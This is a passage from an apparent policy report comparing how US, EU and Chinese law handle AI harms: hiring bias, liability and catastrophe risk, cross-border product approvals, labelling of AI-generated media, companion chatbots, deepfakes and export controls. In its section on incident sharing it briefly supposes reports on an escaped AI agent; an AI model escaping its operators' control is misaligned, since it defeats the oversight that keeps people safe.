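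Enforcers often start with the "four-fifths rule", which compares selection rates. If a chatbot recommends 60 of 200 men for interview and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 20%:

20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67

A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, but not proof of a violation. The employer can answer that the tool measures something the job requires. The claimant can still win by showing that another method would have served the employer equally well, with less adverse effect on women.

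Disparate impact matters more for AI than for human recruiters, because a model has no motive for a claimant to prove. It may learn from past hiring that gaps in employment predict rejection, and so disadvantage mothers even though nobody designed it to consider sex.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether this law applies to the software company as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That group could be very large, as Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through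 its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

In another lawsuit, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold AI's scores for job applicants are consumer reports under a 1970 law on credit reporting. If the claim succeeds, applicants could see their scores and dispute errors. Congress wrote the law with paper files in mind, which supports the argument that old statutes can cover new technology. But nobody can be sure that this one applies until a court rules, and hiring software has already been in wide use for years.

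The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows, arguing that it pushes employers to balance their workforce by race instead of judging merit. The EEOC decided that by the end of September it would close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the concept from its credit rules.

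Congress had not changed employment law, so Mobley's case could continue and applicants can still sue on their own. States can also bring claims. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. But a federal agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has proved discrimination, while a single applicant sees only their own rejection and has no selection rates to compare.

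EU law has a related weakness. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But in *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, although a court may take a refusal to give any information into account. The AI Act's record-keeping duties should make existing discrimination law easier to enforce in such cases, but they don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

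### Which harms existing law reaches

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows better than a regulator how to do so. That incentive is strong only if victims can trace the harm to the company and have lost enough to justify suing, or if an agency acts for them.

| Harm | How far existing law reaches it |
|---|---|
| Injury by a robot or car | Well, if courts can obtain the data |
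| False claims about an AI product | Well, if an agency or a state acts |
| Intentional discrimination | Well, if someone finds evidence of it |
| Wrong medical advice from a chatbot | Late, and with difficulty outside the EU |
| Emotional harm to a teenager | Late, usually after a tragedy |
| Unintended bias in hiring | Late, and only if someone can compare the results |
| Sexual deepfakes and defamation | Late, though a fast court order can limit the damage |
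| Small losses to very many people | Rarely, unless an agency or a group sues |
| Manipulation without a false claim | Patchily; Bowen and Lölfing find no equivalent in Texas's AI law to the EU's ban |
| Catastrophe | Hardly at all |

Some of the delay is avoidable. Under article 8 of the Opinion, a victim of a sexual deepfake in China may ask a court, before any trial, to order the user and the AI provider to stop it if the victim can show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. A comparable order cannot reverse harm that has already happened, such as a missed cancer diagnosis or a child's death.

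Companies can also escape liability when the harm is spread across many people. If an AI shopping assistant steers ten million people to products that cost each of them $5 too much, they lose $50 million in total, but no customer will hire a lawyer over $5. American consumers could combine their claims in a class action, but many companies' terms of use require individual arbitration. European consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people, if they notice the problem and can afford the case.

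Catastrophic harm breaks the incentive itself, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Let a precaution cost c and reduce the yearly chance of an accident by d. If the accident would do harm H and the company has assets A, then:

society gains from the precaution if c < d × H

the company gains from it only if c < d × (the smaller of H and A)

Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent an accident that would do more damage than the company could pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could spend $30 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly risk of a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year but reduce the company's own expected losses by only $10 million, so a company that cared only about money would not take it. Strict liability doesn't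 change this result, and neither does the EU's decision to drop the old directive's option of a €70 million cap on some claims.

As a partial solution, the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so that the company pays for it while it still can. This works only if a smaller accident resembling the catastrophe happens first, and if judges are willing to estimate how close it came to being one. Governments could also require insurance, as they do for drivers. Insurers would then have to price the risk, but in late 2025 some American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

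## How countries have aligned product rules before

A company whose AI reads lung scans can describe its software to American, European and Chinese regulators in much the same way, but it needs a separate approval from each. Makers of cars, medicines and electrical goods have had this problem for decades. Governments have used five methods to ease it, which differ in how much control a government gives up and how much work a company saves.

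### Five methods

Suppose the company spends €100,000 on each market: €30,000 to adapt the software and write the documents, €50,000 on tests, and €20,000 on the regulator's review. Without alignment, two more markets cost another €200,000. The last column of the table shows the cost of those two markets if governments add the methods one at a time, from top to bottom.

| Method | What a government gives up | What the company saves | Cost of two more markets |
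|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Its own definitions | Some explaining and rewriting | Nearly €200,000 |
| Common technical standards | Its own technical specifications | Adapting the product and its documents | €140,000 |
| Acceptance of foreign tests | Its insistence on its own laboratories and inspectors | Repeated tests | €40,000 |
| Acceptance of foreign approvals | The power to refuse what another government has approved | Repeated reviews | €0 |
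| Identical rules | The power to change its rules alone | Keeping track of several laws | €0 |

Some of these methods achieve little on their own. If two governments accept each other's tests but keep different requirements, the company can use one laboratory but still has to run two tests. If they write identical rules but each requires its own tests and approvals, entering two more markets still costs the company €140,000.

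Agreement on broad principles saves companies even less work than a shared vocabulary does. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee a database of digital regulation, compared 11 comprehensive sets of AI rules with the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles had been endorsed by 47 governments. China devoted more than 30% of its requirements to fairness, and the EU 15%. To promote fairness, China also requires content moderation, while the EU requires human oversight. Both have rules against discrimination, but China's cover matters such as discriminatory pricing by recommendation algorithms and the EU's cover social scoring and bias in training data, so a company can't reuse much of its work on one set of rules to comply with the other.

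### The two vehicle agreements

Carmakers have the most complete system of internationally aligned rules. Governments negotiate them at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva that runs two parallel agreements.

Under the 1958 Agreement, governments write common UN vehicle regulations and accept each other's approvals. A country chooses which regulations to apply and may keep its own law alongside them. But it must accept approvals that other parties have granted under the latest version of any regulation it applies (European Commission, 2015). If the French authority has approved a headlight under a regulation that Japan also applies, the maker needs no Japanese approval. By November 2026, 23 authorities had entered 153,000 approvals in a shared database, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

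The EU belongs to the 1958 Agreement, but the United States and China do not. Self-certification is an obstacle for the United States, because American makers certify their own cars and no authority issues an approval that other countries could accept. The German carmakers' association VDA says in *Harmonization of conditions for approval* that this bars the United States from joining. But Australia belongs without issuing such approvals, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and China stays out although it approves cars before sale. A government also has to be willing to admit cars that only foreign officials have checked.

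All three jurisdictions belong to the 1998 Agreement, which requires much less of its members and does not make them accept each other's approvals. The treaty text, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), allows a new global regulation only by consensus, so one objection can block it. A government that votes in favour must put the regulation through its own rule-making process and report every year until it decides. It may still reject the regulation if it gives its reasons, and it may always set stricter rules.

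### Driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted identical rules on fully automated driving under both agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted, all in favour. In a separate vote, 13 parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States and China, approved the same text.

The rules set few numerical requirements. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, record driving data, and monitor and report on performance after sale. They must also present a "safety case", which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation,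 test tracks and real roads.

The version under the 1958 Agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties on 30 July, and the regulation will be considered adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. The version under the 1998 Agreement has existed since the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a government adopts it.

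| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 Agreement | Party | Not a party | Not a party |
| 1998 Agreement | Party | Party | Party |
| Effect of the June 2026 rules | Regulation 185, with acceptance of approvals, from about the end of January 2027 | A duty to consider them; Sidley thinks the government will almost certainly not copy them into law | A national rule based on the draft, with more detailed provisions |
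| What a maker needs | One approval, valid in every country that applies the regulation | Its own certificate that the car meets federal standards | A separate Chinese approval |

China and the United States helped lead the drafting of the UN's global regulation on automated driving systems, together with the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Governments that write a regulation together may still apply it differently at home.

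The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, supported the global text but warned the road-safety regulator against copying it. Federal vehicle standards have to be objective and measurable, so that a maker can tell whether its car complies. The global text requires an automated car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and there is no agreed way to measure that. The Alliance also objected that audits of a company's internal processes don't fit the federal standards, which apply to the finished car.

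Its members would have to pay for those audits, but the point about measurement is fair. Two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree on whether the risk is reasonable. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country importing a car mostly has to accept the judgement of the country that approved it.

Accepting foreign approvals is even riskier when the underlying rules differ. In August 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected in *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025) that Europe would be putting trade ahead of lives. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists drowsiness warnings and intelligent speed assistance as features that only the EU requires. But the American rule on automatic emergency braking, due in September 2029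 if it survives a court case, is stricter than the EU's.

The tariff cuts in the same deal, which did not require anyone to decide whose cars are safer, moved faster. EU legislators agreed on them in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on implementation of EU-US trade deal* (2026).

### Shared principles for medical devices

Regulators from all three jurisdictions also meet in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group whose documents are not binding. In January 2025 it published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, which sets out ten principles for AI in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should, for example, keep test data separate from training data, test the device on the kinds of patients it is meant for, assess how well doctors and the software perform together,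 and watch for problems after sale.

Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) note in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* that the IMDRF's ten principles are practically identical to ones the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada issued in 2021. The wider group adopted the earlier text nearly unchanged. That was probably easy because the principles set no thresholds. One regulator can require software that reads scans to find 90% of cancers and another can require 95%, and both can follow all ten principles.

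IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a more detailed draft published in April, has appendices on common evaluation metrics and labelling. Common metrics would save companies more than principles do, because a company could run one test and report the result to every regulator, even if each regulator kept its own pass mark.

The forum's record suggests that members will adopt such a text only in part. Its predecessor recommended four risk classes for devices in 2012, but *The EU Medical Device Regulation and the U.S. Medical Device Industry* notes that categories still vary, with three in the United States. The European Commission has complained that EU and American device rules "remain divergent, resulting in double controls", according to RAPS's *EC Cites Regulatory Controls for Medical Devices*. The United States, Australia, Brazil, Canada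 and Japan have gone further and accept a single audit of a device maker's quality system, but the EU is only an observer.

### Medicine factories and device reviews

The EU and the United States tried something more ambitious with their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), which covered telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices. Each side kept its own requirements but agreed to accept checks by the other side's inspectors or testing bodies. The medicines part now works, but the medical device part never became fully operational.

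For devices, European notified bodies would have reviewed some American applications under the 510(k) route, which covers devices that resemble existing ones. According to the trade magazine MD+DI, they would have checked selected low- and medium-risk devices against American requirements. A three-year transition was supposed to show that both sides' assessors were equally good. But the two sides did not finish the formal list of approved assessors on time, as Clinica's *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile* reported, and neither was ready to begin when the transition ended.

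The medicines part concerned good manufacturing practice, the rules that keep a factory's drugs pure and correctly dosed. It also stalled at first. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the two sides never fully implemented the 1998 text and amended it in 2017. The EU then confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories to an equivalent standard. The FDA assessed the EU's national authorities one by one, confirming the first group in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019. It finished its assessments for veterinary medicines in May 2026.

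Since July 2019, European importers have been able to skip repeat testing of human medicines made and tested in the United States. Since October 2025, EU authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case. The arrangement still excludes vaccines, and either side may carry out its own inspections in exceptional cases.

The choice of inspectors probably explains much of the difference. Under the FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), the FDA would rely on European regulators for medicines but on conformity assessment bodies for devices. Those bodies are mostly private companies, and device makers choose and pay them. The FDA can study how another government agency trains and supervises its inspectors. Doing the same for dozens of competing firms is harder, and each firm would have had to learn a foreign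 legal test.

The medicines inspectors also had a narrower job. They reported on whether a factory was clean and well run, and each government still decided for itself which drugs to approve. A device review comes much closer to deciding whether patients may use the device.

But the medicines part had these advantages in 1998 too, and it still went unused for 19 years. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement* attributes the delay mainly to the time the two sides needed to trust each other. Joint pilot inspections helped, and in 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer power to rely on foreign inspections. A similar agreement on AI might take just as long, and AI products change much faster than medicine factories.

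### International AI standards

The most developed common text for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the international bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, audits its own work and corrects faults. An outside auditor can certify compliance. Related standards define AI terms, give guidance on risk and set requirements for the auditors.

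China helps write these standards as a full member of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which first met in Beijing in 2018. It has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard. Committee members vote as national bodies, so neither the United States nor China can dictate the text. The committee is therefore one of the few places where American, European and Chinese engineers already agree on wording about AI.

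The American counterpart, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, divides the work into four functions, which correspond roughly to parts of ISO/IEC 42001:

| NIST function | Related part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and leadership |
| Map | The organisation's context and the effects of its AI on people |
| Measure | Monitoring, evaluation and internal audit |
| Manage | Treating risks and correcting faults |

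A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST and a Singaporean agency have made one for their two frameworks. Fritz and Giardini prefer this approach to a single worldwide rulebook, which they consider neither realistic nor desirable. A company can use a crosswalk to see which documents it can reuse, but regulators don't have to accept them.

The EU did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with its AI Act. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office found in May 2024 that the standard did not fully align with the Act. The European standards bodies therefore wrote their own standard, EN 18286. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as mainly for providers of high-risk systems in any sector.

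The mismatch arises partly because the two texts deal with different risks. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives and chooses which of its activities to include. The AI Act protects people outside the company, and ELOT's draft *prEN 18286* refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights for the rights at stake. Chinese and American companies can follow a standard that relies on the Charter, but their governments are unlikely to adopt it.

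The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* notes that an annex to the draft European standard, EN 18286, matches its requirements to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so most organisations can adapt an existing system instead of building a new one. But EN 18286 covers only quality management, which is one part of what the AI Act requires.

A management-system certificate does not prove that a product is safe. Suppose one company's chatbot for identifying skin cancer misses 5% of melanomas and another company's misses 30%. Both companies can hold the certificate if they set targets, follow their procedures and record the results. The auditor examines a sample of those records but does not test either chatbot on photographs.

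The French medical device company Poly Implant Prothèse had a certified quality system while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone. It hid this from its auditors until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. A regulator that accepted a foreign ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of product tests would run a similar risk. The certificate is more useful for avoiding repeat audits of a company's procedures.

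### Which AI applications meet the conditions

Four conditions seem to have helped the successful agreements, though there are too few cases to show that all four are necessary. The regulators do comparable jobs, as medicines inspectors do. They can measure performance, which makes rules for headlights easier to align than rules for safety cases. They trust whoever does the testing. The governments also want the same result, such as uncontaminated pills, for reasons that have little to do with ideology.

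| Application | Comparable regulators | Measurable performance | Trusted testers | Low ideological stakes | Strongest method within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads medical scans | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Acceptance of foreign tests |
| Cameras that stop dangerous machines | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptance of foreign tests |
| Driverless cars | Partly | Partly | Yes, within the 1958 Agreement | Mostly | Similar requirements, separate approvals |
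| Credit scoring | Yes | Accuracy, but not fairness | Few | No | Common tests of accuracy |
| Hiring tools | No | Not for fairness | Few | No | Shared vocabulary and document formats |
| AI companions | No | No | No | No | Shared vocabulary |
| General chatbots | No | Partly | Few | No | Shared vocabulary |

AI tools that read medical scans meet the conditions best, since regulators in the United States, the EU and China ask for nearly the same evidence about them and could accept one laboratory's results. The regulators are much less likely to accept each other's approvals, because private bodies still make the European decision, an arrangement that caused trouble in 1998.

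Driverless cars are harder to test than a camera that stops a saw, because their performance is harder to measure, whereas a blade's stopping time means the same in Shanghai as in Lyon. The shared database of approvals may eventually help. Its managers are considering adding a collection of driving scenarios, which could let authorities test different cars in the same situations.

For credit and hiring, a government could accept a foreign test of accuracy and still apply its own test of fairness. This would save companies that supply credit-scoring tools to banks a good deal of work, because accuracy at predicting repayment is measurable and lenders everywhere care about it. Suppliers of hiring tools would save less. Employers don't agree on what makes a good employee, so even a test of accuracy would need a separate target for each job.

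## What the three could agree on for AI

EU and Californian rules on AI-generated media both began to apply on 2 August 2026. California had planned to start in January but waited for the EU, according to the National Law Review. State Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote the Californian law, called the coordination unprecedented (Piedmont Exedra, *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*, 2026). China's labelling rules had already been in force for eleven months. The three are closer on labelling than on most AI subjects, but a company that sells an image generator in all three still has to build some features separately.

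California stands in for the United States here because there is no federal labelling duty. President Biden's 2023 order on AI encouraged marking synthetic content, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

### Labels on AI-generated media

A picture can be identified as AI-made by a visible notice for viewers or by a hidden marking that software can detect. The hidden marking is either metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) or a watermark (a pattern in the picture itself that people can't see).

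In the EU, the provider adds the hidden marking and the deployer adds the visible notice. Routine editing is exempt from the marking duty. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 also exempt translations, source code and short outputs. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, even a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake, but someone who posts one for fun is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only carries it.

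A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, fills in the technical detail. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Providers who sign promise to use both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, and to let anyone check content for their markings free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detection tools work together, so that a fact-checker doesn't have to try each company's tool. IPTC, a standards body for news media, believes that C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, is the only existing technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata.

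China requires the AI service itself to add a visible label whenever the output could confuse or mislead the public. On images, the height of the label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side, according to Bird & Bird's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*. For an image of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the text must be at least 54 pixels high. The service must also write its name or code and a reference number into the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* relays a Chinese official's explanation that the regulator wanted a system most platforms could afford.

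China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) also require anyone who posts AI-generated content to declare it. The platform must check the metadata and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if the metadata shows it, possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, or suspected to be AI-generated if there are only other traces. A service can supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts the duty to label it, but must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

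California has moved away from visible labels. Its law originally required providers to offer users an optional visible label, but an amendment, SB 1000, abolished that requirement on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must still add a hidden marking to images, video and audio. This marking must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and be extremely hard to remove. SB 1000 also extended the law to providers with fewer than a million users.

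| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | Deployers, for deepfakes and some public-interest text | No longer required of AI providers | AI services, where content could mislead; users and platforms when they publish it |
| Hidden marking | Providers, for audio, images, video and text | Providers, for audio, images and video | AI services, in file metadata |
| Free checking tool | For providers who sign the Code | Yes | Not required |
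| Platforms | Few duties under the AI Act | Large ones must detect, show and preserve origin data | Must check metadata and label posts |
| Dates | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems | 2 August 2026; large platforms from 1 January 2027; cameras and recorders from 1 January 2028 | 1 September 2025 |

One design can probably satisfy all three sets of rules on hidden marking. The generator would put a watermark in the picture, write the Chinese fields into the metadata, and then sign the whole file in the C2PA format. According to Digital Policy Alert, China's official guide for images builds on XMP. XMP is a general metadata format that the American company Adobe created and that is now an international standard, so the formats differ less than the laws do. The visible label would be a setting that is on in China and available to deployers in Europe.

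The design could still fail after publication. A Chinese platform must add its own name or code to the file's metadata. C2PA signatures reveal changes to a file, so if the platform doesn't support C2PA, adding this could make a properly marked picture look tampered with. Engineers could fix this with an agreed way for platforms to sign their additions. Metadata is also easy to remove, as TechInformed points out, which is why the European Code requires a watermark as well.

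A disagreement about privacy would be harder to fix. California generally forbids the checking tool from revealing personal information, and under the EU's Code, providers are to leave sensitive information out of the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. In China, a reference number in the file, combined with real-name registration and stored logs, could help the authorities identify who made a satirical video. The three could still agree on a field that shows AI made the picture without agreeing on who may trace its author.

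The rules in force also don't establish that the markings work equally well for everyone. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor China requires detection to be tested across languages, types of cultural content or demographic groups, and that the rescinded American order didn't either. A shared test could measure how often a tool finds a marking after a platform has compressed the file, and how often it wrongly flags human work. Every government could use the results, including one with stricter rules on who must label what.

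### Companions, sexual deepfakes, incidents and politics

The other subjects differ more in what governments are trying to achieve:

| Subject | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Tell users it is AI unless this is obvious; don't exploit their age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm | State laws: reminders that it is AI, and a plan for users who mention suicide | No virtual relatives or partners for minors; limits on dependency at any age; help for users in extreme distress |
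| Sexual deepfakes | No systems that make them without consent or lack reasonable safeguards | Federal crime to publish them; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Pornography is illegal even with consent |
| Incidents | "Without undue delay" for the most powerful models | California: 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger; New York: 72 hours | General cybersecurity rules: at most four hours for relatively serious incidents |
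| Political content | Systems for influencing elections are high-risk from December 2027 | The First Amendment protects almost all of it | No content that endangers state security or the political system; filing before launch |

**Companion chatbots.** A company could offer one companion worldwide if it followed China's limits on relationships with minors, the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable users, and whichever American rule requires the most frequent reminders that the user is talking to an AI. It would need reliable age checks and, in Europe, a lawful basis for collecting the data. The commercial cost would be high, because American teenagers would lose features that American law allows.

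Governments are further apart than this design suggests. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the provider could rule out certain harms. According to DLA Piper (2025), he was concerned that it could amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. Six months later China announced its ban on virtual partners for minors. China also regulates emotional attachment in adults, while American state laws concentrate on children and suicide, as an article in Just Security observes. The article recommends that the United States learn from China and treat dependency as a risk at every age. A federal law that limited how affectionately software may talk to adults would face a serious free-speech challenge, so the three could realistically agree on, at most, the notice that the user is talking to AI and a procedure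 for emergencies.

**Sexual deepfakes.** An image generator that refuses to make any realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, or any sexual image of a child, would meet most of the requirements in all three jurisdictions. In China, the provider would also have to block other pornography. The EU's ban is narrower than this filter because it allows images to which the person has explicitly consented. It also allows edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual act shown, according to the text in Osborne Clarke (2026).

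The three governments want nearly the same result here, and a common rule would help victims as well as save companies money. A victim in Lyon may find that an app in one country made the image and a website in another published it. If authorities accepted the same form of complaint and passed it on quickly, she would not have to start again in each country.

**Incident reports.** A company can use one reporting procedure for every regulator if it meets the shortest deadline. The OECD has proposed a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Common descriptions would let regulators count similar failures in the same way, even if their deadlines stayed different.

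Sharing the reports between governments is much harder. A report on an escaped AI agent may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to tell the industry ministry about such flaws within 48 hours, and American officials worry that Chinese intelligence agencies learn of them too. The United States and the EU could exchange detailed reports, while China might receive a short warning that omits the technical method.

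China's demands on political content are specific. Under a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a provider has to test its chatbot on at least 300 questions it should refuse, and the chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of them. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 questions that it should answer.

An American company could legally apply these refusals worldwide, because the First Amendment restricts the government and leaves companies free to decide what their products won't discuss. But few customers elsewhere would want such a chatbot, and the US government could not lawfully promise to impose the same rule on everyone. A general chatbot will answer political questions unless someone stops it, so harmonised rules on hiring or medicine would not let its developer offer one version in all three markets.

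### Speech and security as obstacles

American free-speech law also limits labelling. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The judge noted that the required disclaimer would have filled the screen of the parody video at issue. China's 5% rule requires a far smaller label, but a federal duty to put visible labels on satire would probably still be challenged in court. Hidden markings are easier to defend because they don't change the message, which makes them a better subject for an international agreement.

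Security exceptions would survive any agreement on civilian uses. The EU's AI Act excludes military AI, and world trade law lets governments depart from their commitments when protecting essential security interests. These exceptions cause little trouble for AI that reads medical scans. They matter more for a general-purpose model that both hospitals and armies can use, because a foreign inspector testing it for civilian use may also learn about its military use.

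The United States uses export controls to slow China's progress in AI. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had rented such chips abroad because they could not import them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

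China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A French hospital could therefore use a Chinese model that reads scans online without a licence, but installing it on the hospital's own computers might require one. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

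The three can still agree on what a label should look like despite both sets of controls. But the controls make harmonised approvals less valuable for products that depend on restricted chips or models. They also make cooperation on advanced models harder, because a government trying to slow a rival's developers will be reluctant to tell them how it tests for dangerous abilities.

The United States and the EU also quarrel over digital law. In a joint statement in August 2025 they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU maintained that its digital rules were not negotiable. That December, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the US trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry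 Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's platform law. These disputes could make it politically awkward for an American administration to adopt anything that looks like an EU rule, even if American companies already follow it.

### The diplomatic routes

China has set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, but does not name the United States or any EU country. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

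The organisation's broad published aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no power to write binding rules, inspect companies or recognise approvals. The organisation could still matter if its members adopted Chinese technical standards, for instance for labels, because a company that sells in Indonesia and Pakistan would then have a reason to support those standards. It is an unpromising place for the three to negotiate unless the United States and the EU join.

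The United Nations includes all three. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. China favours this route, which gives developing countries a voice. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI and voted against the appointment of the panel's members. The dialogue is a forum for discussion, so even full American participation would not produce enforceable rules.

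American and European officials have worked together more closely at the OECD, which runs a reporting system for AI developers on behalf of the G7. The University of Turku contrasts this work with China's preference for the UN. The EU has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, as the United States did under Biden. The convention legally binds countries that ratify it, but it sets out principles, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Council of Europe.

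In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known understanding on AI between the United States and China. It covers only that decision, and it required no inspection, no shared definition of AI and no change to any commercial product.

### Two parties or three

The United States and the EU have the best prospects for a detailed agreement. They already share much of the vocabulary for incident reports, their companies use the same marking technology, and the AI Act lets EU regulators exchange reports with foreign counterparts. California has shown that a state can align its dates with the EU's even while the federal government and the EU are arguing. But a state can't sign a treaty, and Congress may override some state laws.

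The EU and China are closer to each other in legal method. Both require labels on AI-generated content by law, and both have medical devices checked before sale. A table matching the metadata fields in their labels would be useful and would not commit either government to the other's views on speech. Of the three pairs, the United States and China have the least in common in ordinary product rules, and their rivalry makes technical exchanges suspect in both countries.

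In the rough calculation based on the Commission's 2021 study, China accounted for about two-thirds of the extra cost of selling in all three markets, so even perfect alignment between the EU and the United States would remove only about a third. Sharing a label with China would hardly reduce the rest, because the developer would still need a different model there.

The most realistic agreement among the three is probably a set of technical standards that each government can adopt separately. Engineers could match the metadata fields, agree on a test for markings and define a form for incident reports without waiting for a treaty. The standards would have to leave out who may trace an author and what a chatbot may say.

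### Applications or catastrophes

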